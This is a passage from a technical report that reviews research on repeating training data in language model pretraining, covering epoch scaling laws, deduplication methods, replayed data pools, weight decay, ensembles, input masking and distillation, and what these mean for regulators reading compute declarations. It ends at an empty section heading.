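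In the last experiment, total tokens per parameter stayed at 20, and half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model processed eight times. This repetition raised the loss less in larger models. Compared with training on fresh text alone, the increase on web text fell from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion, and on code from 0.034 to 0.027. Repeating only part of a corpus follows a somewhat different law from repeating all of it, but the trend with size is still informative. The embeddings again account for most of this trend, so it is doubtful that a model of 100 billion parameters would tolerate repetition better than one of 10 billion.

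Researchers also disagree about how much compute a developer can usefully spend on a fixed corpus. For 500 million unique tokens, the curves fitted by Chai and Xiong put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and predict that spending more compute in any way within their grid makes the model worse. But the lowest loss they measured near that corpus size came from the largest model in the grid, which had 361 million parameters, at four epochs. Lovelace and colleagues still got better results on 500 million tokens with nearly eight times as much compute, by training a much larger model for only three epochs. The two groups used different corpora and settings, including weight decay, which Chai and Xiong did not use. Chai and Xiong also accept that models larger than those in their grid could bring gains beyond the compute at their predicted optimum. The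 evidence therefore suggests a limit on useful epochs but no clear limit on useful compute.

### When fitted and measured values disagree

Not every conflict arises because studies hold different things fixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, released in July 2026, reports that the value of a repeated token falls as tokens per parameter increase, while Chai and Xiong find that it rises.

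The July law keeps the effective-data approach of 2023 but lets the decay constant vary. The value of repeated tokens over R − 1 extra epochs is

η = k/(R − 1) × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/k))

k = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

where K is another fitted constant, with a natural logarithm of 10.93. As in the 2023 law, k is the ceiling on what repetition can add, as a multiple of the corpus. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, the ceiling is about 19 times the corpus for a model of 14 million parameters and about 4 times for one of 600 million (own arithmetic). Extrapolating further, the study concludes that the four-epoch rule suits only models of around 3 billion parameters with a standard amount of data, and that larger models should train for fewer epochs.

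The two exponents nearly cancel when the corpus is fixed. Multiplying out the formula gives k proportional to U^(−0.42) × N^0.01 (own arithmetic), so the fitted value of a repeat depends almost entirely on corpus size and hardly at all on model size. Read this way, the law implies that larger corpora tolerate less repetition. This reading conflicts with the fixed-corpus experiments, in which larger models overfit sooner.

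For a model of 300 million parameters trained for eight epochs, the July law gives η as 0.77 with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter and 0.56 with 20 (own arithmetic). Chai and Xiong's grid puts it below one half at 2.5 and slightly above one half at 20. The two studies therefore roughly agree where data is plentiful and differ most where it is scarce.

Part of the difference comes from how each study obtains η. Chai and Xiong derive it from measured one-epoch runs at each model size, interpolating between them. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* solves a fitted law for the η that reproduces the observed loss. Any error in the fitted law ends up in η, which is why the empirical values sometimes exceeded 1.

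Small errors in the loss become large errors in η because the loss curve is so flat. In the example with 59 million parameters and 25 billion tokens, shifting the measured loss by 0.002 bits per byte can put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. The one-epoch fit in the July study has a typical error of about 4% of the loss, eight times the 0.5% change in the best-known 2023 result when four epochs replaced fresh text. An error that large could easily produce spurious trends. When Chai and Xiong applied the fitted-law method to their own grid, the rise with tokens per parameter disappeared and no consistent trend replaced it.

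Effective-data laws also cannot describe the most damaged runs, which end with a higher loss than one epoch over the same unique tokens. Chai and Xiong could make that comparison for 80 repeated runs, of which 21 ended with a higher loss, in one case by 3.21 bits per byte. Fitting an effective-data law to all their runs distorted its other constants, which made its predictions wrong for some of the one-epoch runs too. Its typical error was 13%, compared with 3% for a law with an added penalty.

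For these reasons the measured values are the better evidence, at least for models trained without weight decay. The July study, however, tuned weight decay for its runs and used values as high as 1.6. Strong weight decay protects a model most when it has little unique text, which is where the two studies differ. A developer who tunes it carefully may therefore get more from repeats on a small corpus than Chai and Xiong's formula predicts. Reading η off measured curves at several strengths of weight decay would settle the question.

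### Theory and the shape of the loss curve

Some theoretical work supports the view that larger corpora tolerate more epochs. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Linear regression is far simpler than a language model, but it allows exact proofs.

They proved that with few epochs, each extra pass helps almost as much as a pass over fresh examples. After that the benefit levels off, at a ceiling proportional to the logarithm of the corpus size, because U noisy examples contain limited information and the error can't fall below a certain minimum. A single pass at a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, ends with an error above that minimum by a factor that grows with log U. Extra epochs close this gap, which is larger for a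 larger corpus.

The argument depends on a constant learning rate. Yan and colleagues note that if the rate decreases during training, one pass gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, so the ceiling no longer has to grow with the corpus. Developers of language models normally decrease the rate. In a second model, with features as unevenly distributed as words in natural text, the ceiling grew as a power of the corpus size.

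To test the idea on a language model, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on each of five corpora of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens for 100 epochs, again with a constant learning rate. The point at which effective data fell to 75% of total tokens came later for larger corpora, increasing linearly with the logarithm of corpus size, with a correlation of 0.97 across the five corpora. This agrees with Chai and Xiong and conflicts with the July law. But every run used the same model size, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of unique tokens matters on its own or only relative to the number of parameters.

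*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* cites this theorem as proof that the benefit of repetition grows with model size. That is a misreading, probably due to notation, because N in the theorem is the number of training examples, not model size.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, tracked the loss during long repeated runs on small corpora of 10 to 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, while the validation loss fell and then rose, reaching its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs for a fixed model size. Larger models reached the minimum earlier, as in the other experiments on a fixed corpus.

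Corpus size made less difference than the other results would suggest. In Chai and Xiong's runs, the best epoch count grew roughly as the square root of unique tokens per parameter, so it would change about threefold over a tenfold range of corpus sizes. Yang and colleagues' range of 9 to 14 epochs is a change of at most about 1.6 times. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues followed the validation loss during each run, while Chai and Xiong trained a separate run for every epoch count and reduced the learning rate at the end of each.

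Their theory explains why the loss rises at all. They analysed a simplified model that makes predictions from a random set of features, and split its error into two parts. One part is common to every model trained on the same data, and it stays bounded however long training lasts. The other part depends on the random features a particular model received, and it can keep growing with further passes over the data. It grows most when the number of parameters is close to the number of training examples. In the simplified model, the damage from repetition therefore also depends on the model's size relative to its data, although an example in that model does not correspond exactly to a token of text.

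### What the laws require from a declaration

None of these laws predicts loss from the epoch count alone. Suppose a developer declares 4 epochs for a model with 1 trillion parameters. If the corpus has 5 trillion unique tokens, as in run B, z is 0.6. If it has 500 billion, z is 6, and the excess loss in Chai and Xiong's formula is about 12 times as large. The unique token count is not enough by itself either, as seen in the two models with 700 million parameters that trained on the same 500 million tokens for five and ten epochs.

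The table lists what each law needs and how it treats a larger model on the same corpus.

| Law | Figures needed | Effect of more parameters with U and R fixed | Largest model trained with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 law | U and R, plus N for the parameter correction | Repeats keep their value, surplus parameters lose theirs | 8.7 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | N, U and R | Penalty rises in proportion to N | 500 million in the fit, 5 billion in test runs |
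| Chai and Xiong | N with embeddings, U and R | Excess loss rises almost in proportion to N | 361 million in the fit, 2 billion in other runs |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | N, U and R | Value of repeats hardly changes | 600 million |

A declaration that already gives the compute needs only two of the three figures, because C ≈ 6 × N × U × R and a reader can work out the third. With the compute and the unique tokens alone, a reader can get part of the way. Rearranging the definition of z gives (own arithmetic):

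z ≈ C/(6U²) − N/U

The first term is an upper limit on z that doesn't depend on model size. For run B, the limit is 0.8 (the true value is 0.6), so if the formula applies, a regulator could tell from the unique token count that the run was not heavily overfitted. The limit is a poor guide to the loss, which also depends on N. All three runs at 2 × 10^19 FLOP in the practical test had the same unique tokens, yet their perplexities ranged from 17.7 to 20.4.

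N, U and R don't include the training settings, and strong weight decay alone cut the penalty by 70%. The constants also come from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than run B. A reader can use N, U and R to tell with some confidence whether a run's repetition was negligible or probably did harm, but not to calculate a precise loss for a model with 1 trillion parameters.

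## Duplicates inside a corpus and what deduplication removes

The laws in the last two sections describe developers who repeat a whole corpus a known number of times, but text also repeats unplanned. Web crawlers collect the same page on every visit, news sites republish each other's articles, and thousands of pages carry the same cookie notice. A developer who makes one pass over such a collection can truthfully declare one epoch, although the model has processed some of the text hundreds of times.

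Exact copies can make up most of a corpus. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, removing exact copies cut the collection by 66%, to 12.7 billion documents. The collection had about 37 billion documents before that, so one pass over it would have covered each distinct document almost three times on average (own arithmetic).

Deduplication means removing copies from a corpus before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that removing exact and near copies made training more efficient and made models less likely to reproduce their training text word for word. Deduplication was common practice by 2024, when *Dolma* documented an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens.

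Developers differ in what they count as a copy when they deduplicate. They may remove exact copies, near copies, repeated passages or texts with the same meaning, and each choice gives a different number of unique tokens for the same corpus.

### Exact copies

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code, and identical documents always get identical codes. For the corpus in *The Nordic Pile* (2023), the developers removed any document whose code matched that of an earlier document. This takes little compute, even for billions of documents. But changing a single character produces a different code, so two copies of an article with different dates at the top both stay in the corpus.

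The result also depends on what the developer hashes. The Dolma pipeline first removed the 53.2% of documents whose URL had already appeared. Comparing whole documents then removed 14.9% of the rest, and comparing single paragraphs removed 18.7% of the paragraphs. Matching by URL is the loosest of these tests because a page can change between two visits, in which case the method discards text that appears nowhere else in the corpus.

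### Near copies and the similarity threshold

Developers find near copies by comparing the short runs of tokens in two documents. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct runs that appear in both documents divided by the number that appear in either. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better training sets, uses runs of five tokens and treats documents as duplicates at a similarity of about 0.8 or higher.

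Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so developers use MinHash. It hashes every run of text in a document and keeps the smallest hash value. The probability that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature. Developers then group documents whose signatures mostly agree and keep one from each group. According to *LSHBloom* (2024), the developers of GPT-3, Gopher and Llama 3 used versions of this method.

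The threshold matters most for short texts. Changing one word in the middle of a document alters five runs of five tokens. If each word is one token and the changes are well apart, a 100-token notice with two changed words has a similarity of 0.81 to the original, and one with three changed words has 0.73 (own arithmetic). At a threshold of 0.8, only the notice with two changes counts as a duplicate, while at 0.7 both do. A 1,000-token document can have 22 changed words and still count as a duplicate at 0.8.

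A lower threshold therefore reduces the count of unique tokens, but it also removes otherwise original documents that share a long quotation or a page template. Other matching methods also mistake different documents for copies. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), the SimHash method flagged about 0.7% of web documents as near copies, but some of its matches among long documents were false. For documents longer than 6,000 characters, the team looked for shared passages instead and found that 21.67% of the data was duplicated.

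Deduplication also misses some copies because of computing limits. The Olmo 3 team split its 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts, called shards, and ran MinHash on each separately. MinHash never compared near copies in different shards, so as many as 32 versions of one document can survive (own arithmetic).

### Repeated passages

Two otherwise different documents can share a long passage. A suffix array finds such passages by sorting every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, which puts repeated passages next to each other. The DataComp-LM team used one to remove repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. A shorter minimum removes more text, including ordinary phrases that different writers happen to use.

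Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition remains after MinHash removes near-copy documents. They split the remaining text into lines or sentences, replaced numbers with placeholders, and counted how often each piece occurred in the whole corpus.

| Occurrences of a piece in the corpus | Share of text, split into lines | Share of text, split into sentences |
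|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| 2 to 4 | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 to 20 (own arithmetic) | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| More than 20 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

Keeping one copy of each line would leave 60–68% of the text, and keeping one copy of each sentence would leave 50–59% (own arithmetic). One pass over this corpus therefore counts as one epoch at the document level and an average of 1.5 to 1.7 epochs at the line level.

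The line-level figure is not necessarily more useful for judging the model. In samples that Wang's team inspected, the most frequent pieces were mostly templates, navigation menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while pieces with only a few copies included quotations and ordinary paragraphs worth keeping. The team also cites tests on the FineWeb web corpus in which keeping a single copy of every line produced worse models than removing near-duplicate documents within each web crawl.

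Shards affect repeated passages as well. Suppose that a developer distributes a passage's C copies at random over S shards and deletes every copy that shares a shard with another. The expected share of copies that survives is

(1 − 1/S)^(C−1)

If a passage occurs 100 times, about 17% of its copies would survive with 56 shards, the number the Olmo 3 pipeline uses for this step, and 84% would survive with 560 (own arithmetic). Two developers could therefore apply the same 50-token rule to the same corpus and report different numbers of unique tokens because they split it into different numbers of shards.

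### Texts with the same meaning

None of these methods matches a news report with its translation or paraphrase. Developers find such pairs with an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. SemDeDup, a method from 2023, uses embeddings to remove documents that hashing misses. Similarity of meaning has no natural cut-off, so the number of unique tokens counted this way depends heavily on the chosen threshold and the embedding model.

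Whether two texts count as duplicates may also depend on the model that trains on them. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, took 1,000 web documents and made altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German. They then calculated the gradient of each text for models of different sizes. The gradient determines how training on the text would change the model's weights. If two texts have nearly the same gradient, the model learns little from the second that it hasn't learned from the first.

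In small models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, the two gradients were consistently more similar. The similarity also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps.

Kazdan's team describe the consequence with a formula. If a model trains on n documents that express K equally common meanings, the number of documents that count as independent is about

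n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the gradients of texts with the same meaning agree. For 100 million documents with 50 million distinct meanings, the formula gives 83 million independent documents if ρ is 0.1 and 50 million if ρ is 0.5 (own arithmetic). The same corpus is therefore effectively smaller for a more capable model.

Larger models also need larger corpora, which contain more texts that resemble each other. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from a deduplicated corpus of educational web pages and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million documents, the similarity rose along a predictable curve. In samples of more than 10 million, it rose much faster. In a corpus of machine-written text, the similarity departed from the curve at about a tenth of that size.

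The effect on a finished model is less certain. The team lacked the compute to train models large enough to recognise texts with the same meaning, so they used exact copies as a substitute. They drew training documents at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Models near 34 million parameters followed the normal scaling curve even with small pools, but larger models, up to 344 million parameters, had losses increasingly above it. The team call this substitute pessimistic. A translation also teaches a model something about the second language, which a copy doesn't, so texts with the same meaning probably do less harm.

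### The cost of a small replayed pool

Deduplication always leaves some repetition, and a small remainder can do more harm than its share of the tokens suggests. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* when they repeated a small part of the training text many times. Held-out loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats, and they expressed the damage as a reduction in the model's effective number of parameters. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had too much text for their size and the large ones too little.

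*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with token budgets that grew with model size. The team trained six models of 34 to 344 million parameters on deduplicated web text, with 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. In every run with repeats, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from a pool of documents that each appeared R times, shuffled among the rest. A higher R meant a smaller pool, so the number of repeated tokens and the FLOP stayed the same.

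At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, of which about 690 million came from the pool. That share could be 69 million tokens replayed 10 times, or 690,000 replayed 1,000 times. The loss peaked between these cases, at about 155 replays of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. For the smallest model, it peaked at about 1,400 replays of a pool of 50,000 tokens. Across the model sizes and training lengths, the worst case raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2% (median 3.1%) compared with a run without repeats.

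To explain the peak, the team analysed a linear regression in which the learner observes only some of the features that determine the answer. When each example appears once, the missing features act like random noise, which averages out over many examples. When an example appears 100 times, the same noise appears 100 times, and the learner fits it as if it were a pattern. A pool replayed only a few times has little weight, and a tiny pool takes so little capacity to memorise that it does limited damage to everything else. The harm is greatest when the pool is large enough to take up much of the capacity and each example appears often enough to matter. The simulations have the same kind of peak, although a regression leaves out most of what happens in a language model.

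Chudnovsky and colleagues convert the damage into compute. They fitted a curve to the runs without repeats:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10^5 × C^(−0.317)

For a run with repeats that reached loss L, solving this formula for C gives the compute C* that a run without repeats would have needed. Compute-equivalent loss is the share of the run's compute that this would have saved:

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C*/C

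For the model with 344 million parameters, the compute C was about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. At the worst number of replays, its loss matched that of a run without repeats that used 67% of that compute, so its compute-equivalent loss was 33%. On the fitted curve, this is a difference of about 0.08 nats, or under 3% of the loss (own arithmetic). The curve is so flat here that a small improvement in loss takes a lot of extra compute.

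Leaving out the replayed tokens would have cut compute by 10%, so the 33% loss means that the replays did damage beyond the operations they wasted. The worst-case loss was smaller for the smaller models, at 19% for the two smallest, 21% for the next two and 26% at 153 million parameters.

The conversion is the weak point, because the team estimated the curve's three constants from only six runs. They treat the percentages as point estimates and regard only the peak at an intermediate repeat count as a robust finding. They report that the 33% figure hardly changes when they leave out any one run. The curve misses the runs by up to about 0.015 nats, and an error of that size would put the figure anywhere from 28% to 38% (own arithmetic). The team also trained each setting only once and tested only one training length for the largest model.

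The trend with size is hard to extend to large models. In the team's fit, the worst repeat count falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. It would reach 1, meaning no repetition, at about 60 billion parameters (own arithmetic), so the formula must fail below that size. The team acknowledge this limit. In their fit, the most damaging pool grows slightly slower than compute, with an exponent of 0.93, although they write that it grows faster. The pool does grow faster than the total number of tokens.

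The experiment is still relevant to ordinary corpora. Wang found that pieces of text with more than 20 copies made up 11% to 17% of a corpus after document-level deduplication, similar to the share that Chudnovsky's team replayed. But those pieces are mostly template lines inside otherwise different documents, and nobody has shown that they do as much harm as whole repeated documents.

### Partial repetition with fewer repeats

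Developers who deliberately repeat part of a corpus usually do so a few times. Chai and Xiong tested repetition with models of 45 million parameters trained on web text, code and books. Some of the training tokens came from a subset that the model processed up to 32 times, and the rest were fresh. They tried nine combinations of repeated fraction and repeat count, with three runs each, and all nine gave a higher loss than fresh text alone on every source.

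Their whole-corpus law greatly overstated the cost. When they applied it to the repeated subset and scaled the result by f, the prediction was about four times the measured increase in loss. A separate fit gave

excess loss ∝ f^1.63 × z_sub^0.53

z_sub is the number of extra epochs on the subset divided by the subset's unique tokens per parameter. For a given number of repeats, doubling the repeated share roughly doubles the penalty (own arithmetic).

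Repeated text therefore does less harm when most of the other text is new. A regulator who knows that a developer repeated a tenth of its corpus eight times can use the whole-corpus law as a cautious upper estimate of the harm, but the law is not suitable for heavy replay. For Chudnovsky's worst case, the scaled law predicts an excess loss of more than 40 bits per byte (own arithmetic), although random guessing gives a loss of only 8 and the measured increase was about 0.03.

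### Repeating some sources more than others

A developer can also gain from unequal repetition by repeating its best text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared a broad web corpus with a filtered version that kept the 10% of documents a quality classifier ranked highest. Ten epochs on the filtered text gave better average scores on 22 tasks than one epoch on the whole corpus, provided that the team increased the weight decay. Both runs used the same FLOP, although the whole corpus had ten times as many unique tokens.

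The filtered corpus contained many duplicates because its developers had deduplicated each shard separately. Fang and colleagues tested whether these duplicates helped or hurt by selecting 138 billion tokens from the corpus in different ways and training a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

| Method of choosing the tokens | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
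| Remove all duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from the corpus with its duplicates | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Take the best documents, four copies each | 44.6 | 38.5 |
| Take more copies of better documents, up to four | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Take the best documents, one copy each | 46.1 | 46.0 |

The selection that kept whole groups of duplicates did worst, with an MMLU score close to random guessing. But removing all duplicates before sampling was worse than leaving them in. Documents with many copies tended to be better, and sampling from the original corpus was more likely to pick them, usually only once each. For the last three rows, the team ranked documents by both classifier score and number of copies.

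Keeping one copy of each document worked best here because the corpus was far larger than the training run needed. When the team started from a smaller selection of 280 billion tokens, repeating better documents more often worked best. As text becomes scarcer, a developer gains more from repeating some documents more than others, and the average epoch count becomes less informative about the model.

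The best number of repetitions also differs by subject. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed web text with text from one specialist subject, which made up between 2.5% and 10% of the total tokens before repetition. They repeated the specialist text one to seven times and removed web text to keep the total constant. Loss on new mathematics text was lowest at about five repetitions, and the best number was lower for Wikipedia, code and medical text. The best number had almost no correlation (0.02) with the amount of unique specialist text and rose slightly with model size.

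These results suggest that mathematics text stays useful longer than the other three. The experiments don't directly measure how well repeated mathematics text replaces new mathematics text, because the repeats took the place of web text.

Li and colleagues also found that subjects with a lower loss tolerated more repetition, with a correlation of −0.94 between the best repeat count and the lowest loss. Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite. When they trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, repetition raised the loss faster on sources with more predictable word frequencies. After 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen at all. Chai and Xiong trained each model on a single source, with no other text to limit overfitting, whereas Li's team diluted the specialist text with web text. Chai and Xiong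 also measured how steeply the loss rose after its minimum, while Li's team measured where the minimum was. Neither study establishes which property of a source makes it safe to repeat, but both show that a repeat count suitable for one source can be too high for another.

### Why an average epoch count is not enough

When parts of a corpus repeat at different rates, a developer can still calculate an average epoch count by dividing total tokens by unique tokens, but two runs with the same average can reach different losses. In one comparison by Chai and Xiong, two runs had the same model size, total tokens, unique tokens and average of 1.33 epochs. Half of the first run's tokens came from text that the model processed twice. A third of the second run's tokens came from text that it processed four times, and its loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher. That difference is small, but repeating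 half the tokens once raised the loss by no more than that in a related experiment.

The average number of epochs does not distinguish heavy replay of a small pool from light repetition. Suppose one developer trains on 20 trillion tokens, 10% of them from a 13-billion-token pool replayed 155 times. Another trains once on 18 trillion tokens and then repeats 2 trillion of them once. Both runs average 1.11 epochs. Evidence from small models suggests that the second run loses almost nothing, while replay like that in the first can waste a third of the compute, although nobody has tested either at this scale.

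The order of repeats also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion unique tokens for the same number of epochs, but in some runs they repeated each shard several times before moving on to the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats over the whole run.

The effective number of distinct texts, which Kazdan and colleagues use, is a better statistic but doesn't solve this problem. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each text in the training stream. For Chai and Xiong's pair of runs, it is 67% of total tokens for the first and 50% for the second (own arithmetic), so it correctly ranks the concentrated run as worse. It fails in Chudnovsky's experiment, where it keeps falling as replays increase, while the loss rises and then partly recovers.

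A regulator who already knows the total and unique tokens learns nothing from an average epoch count, since it is total tokens divided by unique tokens. The regulator still doesn't know how much of the text the model processed once, how much a few times and how much hundreds of times.

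## Training methods that get more from the same text

Even if a developer stated how many times its model processed each document, a reader would not know how much the model had learned from it. Two runs with the same number of parameters (N), unique tokens (U) and epochs (R) can end at different losses, because the loss also depends on the order of the text, the training settings and any changes the developer makes to the text between passes.

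### The order and splitting of the same text

Order matters most when training repeats each shard several times in a row. In Chai and Xiong's models of 59 to 511 million parameters, this raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, about 40% of the loss after one epoch (own arithmetic). Shuffling the shards in each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. No developer planning an expensive run would choose consecutive repetition, so it is unlikely to distort many capability estimates.

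Consecutive replay can also hide memorisation. A model that has memorised its corpus usually predicts its training text better than new text. For the model with 511 million parameters, this gap was 0.10 bits per byte after eight normal epochs and only 0.005 after consecutive replay, although the replay run was worse at predicting new text.

Developers can also vary how they split the text into tokens. A tokenizer builds tokens by merging characters and fragments that often occur together, and it normally splits a word the same way every time. BPE-dropout skips some merges at random, so "training" might be one token in one epoch and "train" plus "ing" in the next. Chai and Xiong skipped 5% of merges while training models with 45 million parameters.

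| Epochs | Change in loss from re-tokenizing (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Random splits make the text harder to learn, so they help only once memorisation is the bigger problem. Going from 4 to 16 epochs raised the loss by 0.218 with normal tokens and by 0.054 with re-tokenizing. A developer who can stop at four epochs is therefore better off with normal tokens. Re-tokenizing also splits the same text into more pieces, so total tokens and FLOP rise slightly.

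### Weight decay and ensembles

Strong weight decay limits memorisation, and it cut the penalty for extra epochs by about 70% in Lovelace and colleagues' runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model a developer with unlimited compute could train on a small fixed corpus.

Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. The baseline had the usual weight decay of 0.1, and the team tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. The baseline's best loss was 3.75 nats, from a model with 600 million parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse.

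The team then tuned weight decay as well. The best value rose from 0.8 for 150 million parameters to 3.2 for 600 million and above, about 30 times the usual setting. With these values, larger models kept improving, and the losses of four model sizes followed the curve

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions. If the curve holds, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

Strong weight decay also made more epochs useful. The model with 150 million parameters had 1.3 unique tokens per parameter and did best with 16 epochs. Chai and Xiong's runs without weight decay suggest about five epochs at that ratio (own arithmetic).

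The team got a further gain by training several models on the same text, varying only the starting weights and the order of the text, and averaging the models' scores for each possible next token. Such an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. Kim's team explain this with a theory that a single model learns only some of the useful features in its data, while separately trained models learn different ones. Training each model for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay improved the ensemble, although it made each model worse alone.

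The members have to train separately. In an early test, the team trained ten models jointly as parts of one network, and the loss was only 0.02 lower than a single model's. A jointly trained group and a separately trained group can have the same N, U, R and FLOP, so these figures do not show which one the developer built.

To express the gain in text, Kim and colleagues calculated how much more data the baseline would need to match each method.

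| Method, all on 200 million unique tokens | Unique tokens the baseline would need |
|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 2.09 times as many |
| Ensemble of five such models | 3.75 times as many |
| Estimated limit for infinitely many, infinitely large models | 5.17 times as many |

The 5.17 figure is extrapolated twice, first to infinitely many members and then to infinitely large members, so 3.75 is the better guide to what a developer could build. The baseline also repeated its text for several epochs, so these multiples compare two ways of reusing a corpus and don't measure how close repeated text comes to fresh text.

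The ensemble also took far more compute than the best baseline run, more than 40 times as much if each of the five models made 16 passes (about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, own arithmetic). A declaration would include this compute, but a reader who applied the penalty laws for a single model would expect so many passes over so little text to do harm.

The estimated limit stayed above five times at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. But the 1.4-billion-parameter models had only 0.14 unique tokens per parameter, compared with 5 for run B in the earlier example. A run like B overfits less, so it probably benefits less from strong weight decay.

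In a separate experiment, the team continued training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3% to 30.6% with the original settings. Reducing the batch size, the amount of text processed between weight updates, raised the score to 34.5% on the same tokens. Training for several epochs raised it to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight models reached 40.6%.

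A single model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%, slightly below the ensemble, which used about an eighteenth of the text. But the single model kept the original batch size, and the change in batch size alone accounts for nearly four points of the ensemble's gain.

### Masking part of the input

Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, and researchers had reported that they learn more from limited text than ordinary models do. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens of text. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the reported advantage came from weak regularisation of the ordinary models.

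The team then checked whether masking could still help ordinary models that already had strong weight decay. In their method, masked-input regularisation, the model trains on each piece of text twice, once intact and once with a random share of the tokens replaced by a placeholder. It predicts the next token both times, and the training loss is

loss = loss on intact text + λ × loss on masked text

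where λ sets the weight of the masked copy. A model can't rely on recognising an exact passage and recalling how it continues if parts of the passage are missing.

Xu and colleagues trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters with and without masking, keeping the text, epochs, weight decay and learning rate the same. Masking lowered the loss at every size and for each of five random seeds. The average gain grew from 0.006 nats for the smallest model to about 0.03 for the two largest. On computer code, with no further tuning, the gain was between 0.008 and 0.020 nats.

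The evidence from task performance is much weaker. The largest masked model did better on six of eight measures, but only one difference was clearly larger than the noise. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but random guessing gets 50%.

Xu's team estimate that masking is worth 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique text for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens. To get this figure, they extrapolated the masked runs to an infinitely large model and then calculated how much text the unmasked method would need for the same loss. Their curve for the unmasked method is

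L = 0.306 + 2.249 × U^(−0.125)

with U in billions. On this curve, the 0.03 nats measured with 100 million tokens are worth only about 8% more text (own arithmetic). The gain may be larger for bigger corpora and models, but the 1.3 figure depends heavily on the extrapolation.

Masking also makes the model process every passage twice per epoch, so the run needs about twice the compute of an ordinary run with the same N, U and R. A developer who counted only the intact tokens as D in 6ND would declare about half the operations used.

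### Distillation

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use because every member has to process every request. Distillation avoids this by training a single model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had their eight-model ensemble generate text without any prompt, then trained a student of 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The student's loss was 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain over the best single model. This loss was also below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size trained on the original text alone.

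Text from a single teacher of the same size, 300 million parameters, also helped the student, which roughly matched the 3.43 limit. This is surprising because the teacher had learned only from the 200 million tokens that the student also received. Kim's team suggest that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself, much as an ensemble combines separately trained models.

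A declaration covering only the student's training would leave out the compute for the teacher, which in the first experiment was eight models. Kim and colleagues note that developers pretrain many of today's smaller models by distilling larger ones, so this is already relevant outside the laboratory.

### Paraphrased text

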